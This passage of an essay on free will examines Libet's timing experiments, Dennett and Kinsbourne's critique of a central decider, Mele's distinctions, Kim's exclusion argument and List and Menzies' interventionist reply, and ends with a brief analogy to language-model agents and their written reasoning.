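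The effects of surgery also count against a single gateway. Eccles described patients who lost their speech after surgeons removed the SMA on the side of the brain that controls language, but recovered within weeks. He suggested that the SMA on the other side had taken over. A non-physical will could have two gateways, but one would also expect this recovery if control depends on a network that can reorganise itself.

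Eccles's paper appeared a year before Libet's timing results, which are hard to reconcile with it. If an intention sets off the readiness potential (RP), it should not come a third of a second after the RP begins. In 1985 Eccles therefore proposed a different account, in which activity in the cortex influences when people form their intentions.

Libet disagreed with Eccles about where the mind comes from. According to Closer To Truth's *Libet's Mind Time*, Libet thought the brain generates conscious experience as a "conscious mental field", which is not physical but may be able to act on the brain. In 1999 Libet mentioned a possible test of whether the will can influence nerve cells without nerve connections. The test would check whether people could change the activity of living cortex that surgeons had disconnected from the rest of the brain. Ordinary neuroscience could not explain such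 a change. Nobody had yet done the experiment.

Without that test, Libet relied mainly on experience. Nearly everyone feels able to choose freely, and he preferred theories consistent with this feeling to theories in which it is an illusion. But the feeling does not favour a separate decider, because people cannot observe the brain activity behind their intentions. A choice could feel equally free whether a mental field or the brain alone had produced it.

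Libet also discussed the idea that the mind's effects on the brain are too small to detect, because they fall within the uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows. This would protect the theory from refutation but also make evidence for it very hard to find.

### No single place or moment of decision

Descartes thought that the mind meets the brain in the pineal gland, a small organ near the brain's centre. In *Time and the Observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) argue that many materialists have given up Descartes's non-physical mind but still imagine a place in the brain where information comes together for an inner observer, who becomes conscious of it there. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater.

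Critics of the idea that an inner observer makes our decisions object that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a place for one. The observer would also have to recognise things, compare them and choose between them. If it does so by some unexplained power, it is as mysterious as Descartes's mind. If it has simpler parts that do these jobs, it duplicates what the rest of the brain already does.

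In their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, many processes interpret events in parallel and keep revising the results. The version someone reports may depend on when they are asked, and no version is the definitive record of what they were conscious of.

The order in which people experience events need not match the order in which the brain processes them. In an experiment by Kolers and von Grünau, two spots of different colours lit up one after the other, a short distance apart. People saw a single spot that moved across and abruptly changed colour halfway. The brain could not have produced the new colour until the second spot had lit up, yet people experienced the change as happening before the moving spot reached the second spot's position.

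Libet's students had to match an urge to the position of a moving spot. Their brains represented the spot's position, brightness and motion in different areas and at slightly different times. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that no fact settles exactly where the spot was "in consciousness" when the urge arrived there, because the brain has no single place where the urge and the spot arrive to become conscious. On this view, W is a judgement the brain constructs for an unusual task.

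Dennett and Kinsbourne also describe an experiment by Grey Walter that seems to show the brain deciding before the person consciously does. Patients with electrodes in the motor cortex looked at slides and pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. The button was a dummy, and a signal from the electrodes advanced the projector. The patients were surprised that the projector seemed to anticipate their decisions. They said it advanced when they were about to press the button but had not yet decided to, and they worried that pressing it would advance the projector a second time.

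Dennett and Kinsbourne explain the patients' surprise as the result of a failed prediction. A brain that is preparing to press a button also predicts when the new slide should appear, and here the slide came too soon. The feeling of not having decided yet may be how the brain made sense of the mismatch. This explanation is more modest than the inference that the motor cortex had decided and the patients found out later. Walter apparently never tried delaying the signal to see when the surprise disappeared. Even that would have measured the delay people expect between pressing the button and seeing a slide, not when they become conscious of deciding.

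The argument applies only to short intervals. Dennett and Kinsbourne say the timing of experience is uncertain by up to several hundred milliseconds, and they accept that people normally experience events in the right order over longer periods. Their argument therefore casts much more doubt on Libet's 350 ms gap than on the fMRI predictions based on brain activity seven seconds before the reported decision.

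A decision might still have a definite time, such as the threshold crossing in the accumulator model, even if awareness of it does not. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, researchers could not find an instant when the decision enters consciousness.

Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that deciding takes time and involves much of the brain, so the self is spread over the whole process rather than waiting at the end for a result. In his view, someone who thinks of the self as a tiny point inside the brain will conclude that everything important happens outside it.

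*A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions* (Nield, 2026) reports a proposal that what people call a decision is part of a continuous loop between perceiving and acting, rather than a separate stage. This fits someone walking through a crowd, who keeps adjusting course as gaps open and close and may never choose a route. The proposal is harder to apply to someone who spends a week comparing two job offers and then signs one.

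### Mele on urges and decisions

The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts that people make decisions at particular times, but he doubts that Libet measured the right thing. In *Effective Intentions* (2009), Mele objects that Libet treats urges, wants, intentions and decisions as much the same. If the early RP reflects an urge, or something that may lead to one, the brain has not yet decided to move when the RP begins.

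Mele uses reaction times to estimate when an intention to move *now* arises. Someone who has agreed to press a button at a signal can do it within about 200 ms, including the time taken to detect the signal, so an intention to press now can produce a movement in less than 200 ms. If Libet's students had formed such an intention when the RP began, it would have taken more than half a second to produce the movement. The intention more likely arose much later, at around the time the students reported. This estimate is rough, because people waiting for a signal may have the movement more fully prepared than people waiting for an urge.

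Like Deecke, Mele points out that the students had consciously decided beforehand to take part. Libet classed such decisions as deliberation, which he separated from the intention to act now because a person can deliberate all day and never act. He observed that W stayed close to −200 ms even when students had roughly planned when to move, and took this as a sign that the final step begins unconsciously in all voluntary acts.

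A constant W shows only that the final urge came at about the same time with or without a plan. The plan could still have had an effect. Without their earlier decision, the students would not have been in the laboratory waiting for an urge to flex a wrist. Mele regards the experiments on if-then plans as evidence that conscious distal intentions influence what people do.

None of this requires a separate decider, because a decision to join an experiment can be a brain process too. Mele's distinctions change which brain process counts as the decision, and a slow build-up in the last half-second is a poor candidate.

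### From "my brain did it first" to "I did not do it"

List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, quote the writer Sam Harris on choosing coffee over tea. Harris says that events in his brain made the choice for him, and that he was only "the conscious witness" of his thoughts and actions. Written out in full, the reasoning about Libet's task is:

1. My brain started the movement before I was aware of wanting to make it.
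2. If my brain started something, I did not start it.
3. So I did not start the movement.

The experiments establish at most the first line. The second is a philosophical assumption, and a strange one for anyone who thinks people are physical beings. A footballer who scores cannot truthfully say, "I didn't kick the ball, my leg did." Likewise, if people think and want with their brains, "my brain started it" gives no reason to deny that I started it.

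The second line would be true if I were separate from my brain, since my brain could then act before I did. Anyone who uses this argument to show that people do not make their own decisions therefore assumes the separate self that neuroscience was supposed to have ruled out.

Harris could reply that by "I" he means conscious awareness, which is one of the things the brain produces. This avoids a non-physical self, but it reduces the self to awareness alone. His conclusion is then only that awareness did not start the movement. The person could still have started it, just as a company can sign a contract before its press office hears about it.

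The opposite inference, from "my brain did it" to "I did it", is also unsafe. Epileptic seizures and the movements of an anarchic hand start in the brain, but they happen regardless of what the person wants, so they are not the person's own actions. Libet's students moved because they had understood and accepted the instructions, and they could have stopped if they had wanted to. This dependence on what a person wants and understands is a better test of whose action it is than whether awareness came first.

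### Kim's exclusion argument

A more difficult argument does not depend on timing at all. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed it as a general problem about how mental states can cause anything, and List and Menzies examine what it implies for free will. Suppose that the man who lives between San Diego and San Francisco decides on the San Diego party and buys a ticket. The argument has four premises:

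1. Buying the ticket was a free action only if a mental state, such as his decision, caused it.
2. Anything that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time. In this case, that is the state of his brain.
3. His decision depends completely on his brain state but is not identical to it.
4. If something has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else at that time causes it. The only exceptions are unconnected causes, as when two assassins shoot the same person at once.

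If the premises are true, the brain state caused the purchase and the decision contributed nothing. The argument would still apply if the decision came a full second before the RP, because a brain state would accompany the decision then too. Random events in the brain would not defeat the argument either, since it does not assume determinism. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* presents Kim's argument as one of several academic challenges to what free will may require, including intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and mental causation.

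Kim's own solution was to say that the decision *is* a brain state, so the two cannot compete as causes. List and Menzies reject this. They doubt that a decision is identical to any one brain state, because people can probably make the same decision while in many slightly different ones.

List and Menzies instead reject the fourth premise, the exclusion principle. It is plausible if causing something means producing it by a kind of push, as one billiard ball moves another. But scientists usually look for causes by changing one thing and seeing whether something else changes. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation, interventionism, on this idea. In the simple version that List and Menzies use, a cause has to meet two conditions: if it occurred, the effect would occur, and if it did not occur, the effect would not.

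Suppose the man's brain could have been in one of five states. States A, B and C differ only in the firing of a few cells, while D and E are quite different.

| Brain state | Decision | Ticket bought |
|---|---|---|
| A | San Diego | San Diego |
| B (his actual state) | San Diego | San Diego |
| C | San Diego | San Diego |
| D | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| E | San Francisco | San Francisco |

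The decision meets both conditions. Whenever he decides on San Diego, he buys the San Diego ticket, and if he had not decided on San Diego, he would have been in state D or E and bought the other ticket. State B meets only the first condition. If his brain had not been in exactly state B, it would most likely have been in A or C, and he would still have bought the San Diego ticket. So although B is sufficient for the purchase, the decision makes the difference to whether he buys that ticket.

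List and Menzies give a physical example with the same structure. When boiling water breaks a sealed flask, the exact motion of its molecules is sufficient to break it. But the flask would still have broken if the water had boiled with its molecules moving slightly differently, and it would have stayed intact if the water had not boiled. Boiling therefore makes the difference to whether the flask breaks, even though it consists only of moving molecules.

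### How far the reply goes

List and Menzies sometimes draw a stronger conclusion, that the intention causes an action and the brain state does not. This depends on describing the brain state in very fine detail. If neuroscientists discovered what A, B and C have in common, they could describe a broader pattern of activity that also makes the difference between the two tickets. That pattern would occur whenever the decision did, and only then, so it is hard to see why just one of them could be a cause. But the weaker conclusion, that the decision has an effect, is enough to answer Kim.

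The reply also works only where small differences in the brain would leave the action unchanged. This is probably true of which ticket the man buys, but it may not be true of the exact moment at which someone flexes a wrist for no reason. If the movement starts when fluctuating brain activity reaches a threshold, a tiny change in that activity could shift the movement by half a second while the person's intentions stayed the same. The timing would then depend on the fine details of brain activity rather than on the intention.

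List has been accused of bringing back dualism with his wider views on free will. Why Evolution Is True's *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019) objects to the idea that a real ability to do otherwise could emerge "top down" from molecules. Even if that criticism is right, it does not affect the reply to Kim, because the man's decision in the example does not act on his neurons from above, and his brain state is sufficient for everything he does.

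If decisions depend completely on the brain, no experiment can change a conscious decision while keeping the brain exactly the same. An epiphenomenalist might demand such an experiment, but its impossibility is not evidence that conscious decisions have no effect. Nobody can change a football team's points total without changing the result of a match, but points totals still determine who wins the league.

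So a conscious decision may cause a movement even though it consists of activity in a network of neurons. It might not if one network produces the movement and a different one produces the experience of deciding, but only experiments can show whether that happens. The reply is also about intentions, which people may have without being aware of them, so it does not show that awareness has an effect of its own.

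### Two tests for a post-hoc description

A post-hoc description of a decision is an account that someone forms after the decision has settled and that plays no part in producing it. This definition implies two tests:

- **Timing:** the account arises after the commitment, meaning the point from which the action will follow unless something new prevents it.
- **Change:** if the account had described a different choice or reason, the person would have done the same thing.

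Both tests are necessary because the timing of a thought doesn't show whether it affects the action. A thought that comes after the commitment can still affect the action, as when a driver who has begun to pull out realises that a car is coming and brakes. A thought can also come before the commitment without affecting it, as when a passenger silently predicts which lane the driver will choose. Wegner's theory that conscious thoughts are only previews of actions therefore needs evidence from the change test, even if it is right about the timing.

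The tests give different results for different things that people loosely call "the conscious decision":

| Account | After the commitment? | Action the same if it changed? |
|---|---|---|
| P.S.'s explanation for choosing the shovel | Yes, he had already pointed | Yes |
| A student's report of W | Yes, the wrist had already moved | Yes |
| The urge that the student felt | Unclear, because nobody knows when the brain commits | Unclear, because nobody has changed only the urge |
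| A plan to write a report at a set time and place | No, people made it beforehand | No, adding the time and place changed how many wrote it |

The explanation and the W report describe an action after it has happened, whereas the plan is formed beforehand. Whether the urge is also a post-hoc description is disputed. People arguing about Libet's experiments often treat the W report and the urge as the same thing, but a report made after the movement can describe an urge that influenced the movement.

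The change test is easy to misapply. Removing an account is different from altering it. A driver who knows the way home may take the same route if the satnav breaks, yet take a wrong turn if it gives a wrong instruction. Taking the same route without the satnav therefore does not show that the driver was ignoring it when it worked. The alteration also has to concern something relevant to the action. If the man had thought "San Diego" in Spanish, he would have bought the same ticket, but this does not show that his decision had no effect.

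Changing only the urge is also hard in people, because a magnetic pulse that altered it might disturb the preparation of the movement too. The evidence would be more convincing if several quite different ways of altering the urge all changed the movement, while similar interventions that left the urge alone did not.

### Control systems and degrees of centralisation

Someone who rejects a separate decider can still accept that some parts of the brain contribute more than others to a given choice. The prefrontal cortex helps people keep a goal in mind and resist distractions. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select one movement and hold back others. These are specialised control systems, and one could reasonably say they do much of the deciding.

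Parkinson's disease, which damages the pathways through the basal ganglia, shows how much movement can depend on a control system. Eccles describes a patient with the disease on both sides of the body whose RP before finger movements was large at the top of the head, above the SMA, but almost absent over the motor cortex. He suggested that the motor areas lacked the drive they normally receive through the basal ganglia. People with the disease may struggle to start moving but continue without much difficulty once they are walking or swimming.

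Unlike a separate decider, a control system in the brain is part of the process it controls. Other parts of the brain influence it, disease can damage it, and its work consists of simpler steps that are not themselves decisions. A thermostat controls a heating system in the same way. It switches the boiler on and off in response to the room's temperature, without a smaller thermostat inside it making the decision.

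Centralisation is a matter of degree. One could estimate it by asking how many of a person's choices would change if a certain part of the brain worked differently, and how easily other parts could replace it. Patients recover speech after surgeons remove one supplementary motor area (SMA), which suggests that this area is important but replaceable. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres makes the brain less centralised. After this surgery, P.S.'s two hands chose pictures to match two different scenes, because neither hemisphere had the information that the other was using. Even a brain in which every choice passed through one small area would not contain a separate decider, because that area would still be part of the brain.

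Some researchers treat free will as a set of such capacities. In a 2019 conference abstract, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure described volition as a process built from systems for executive control, agency, "mind-travel" and the self. He had preliminary data from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the brain, and had implemented the theory in an AI system with a body. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, gives a different list, including the ability to act unpredictably when that is useful and to adjust that unpredictability to suit one's goals.

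In November 2026 Verschure proposed measuring free will. If free will consists of several capacities, a measurement could show that someone has more of it when rested than when exhausted, or more for planning a holiday than for resisting a cigarette. Researchers would still have to justify their choice of capacities and the weight of each. Someone who plans brilliantly but cannot stop gambling could score above or below average depending on the weights. A high score would be evidence of good control but not of a separate decider, since a network can have all these capacities without one.

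The same distinction applies to language models. The program that selects each token sits outside the network, but it only applies the network's scores and has no information about what the options mean, so it resembles a weighted die more than a separate decider. Developers can also build an agent in which one model plans and others carry out the plan, or in which a checking program must approve each action. The planner or checker is a specialised control system, and adding it makes the whole agent more centralised. The two tests also apply to what a model writes. An explanation it gives after answering is a post-hoc description of that answer, but reasoning it writes first often is not, since inserting a mistake into that reasoning can change the answer.
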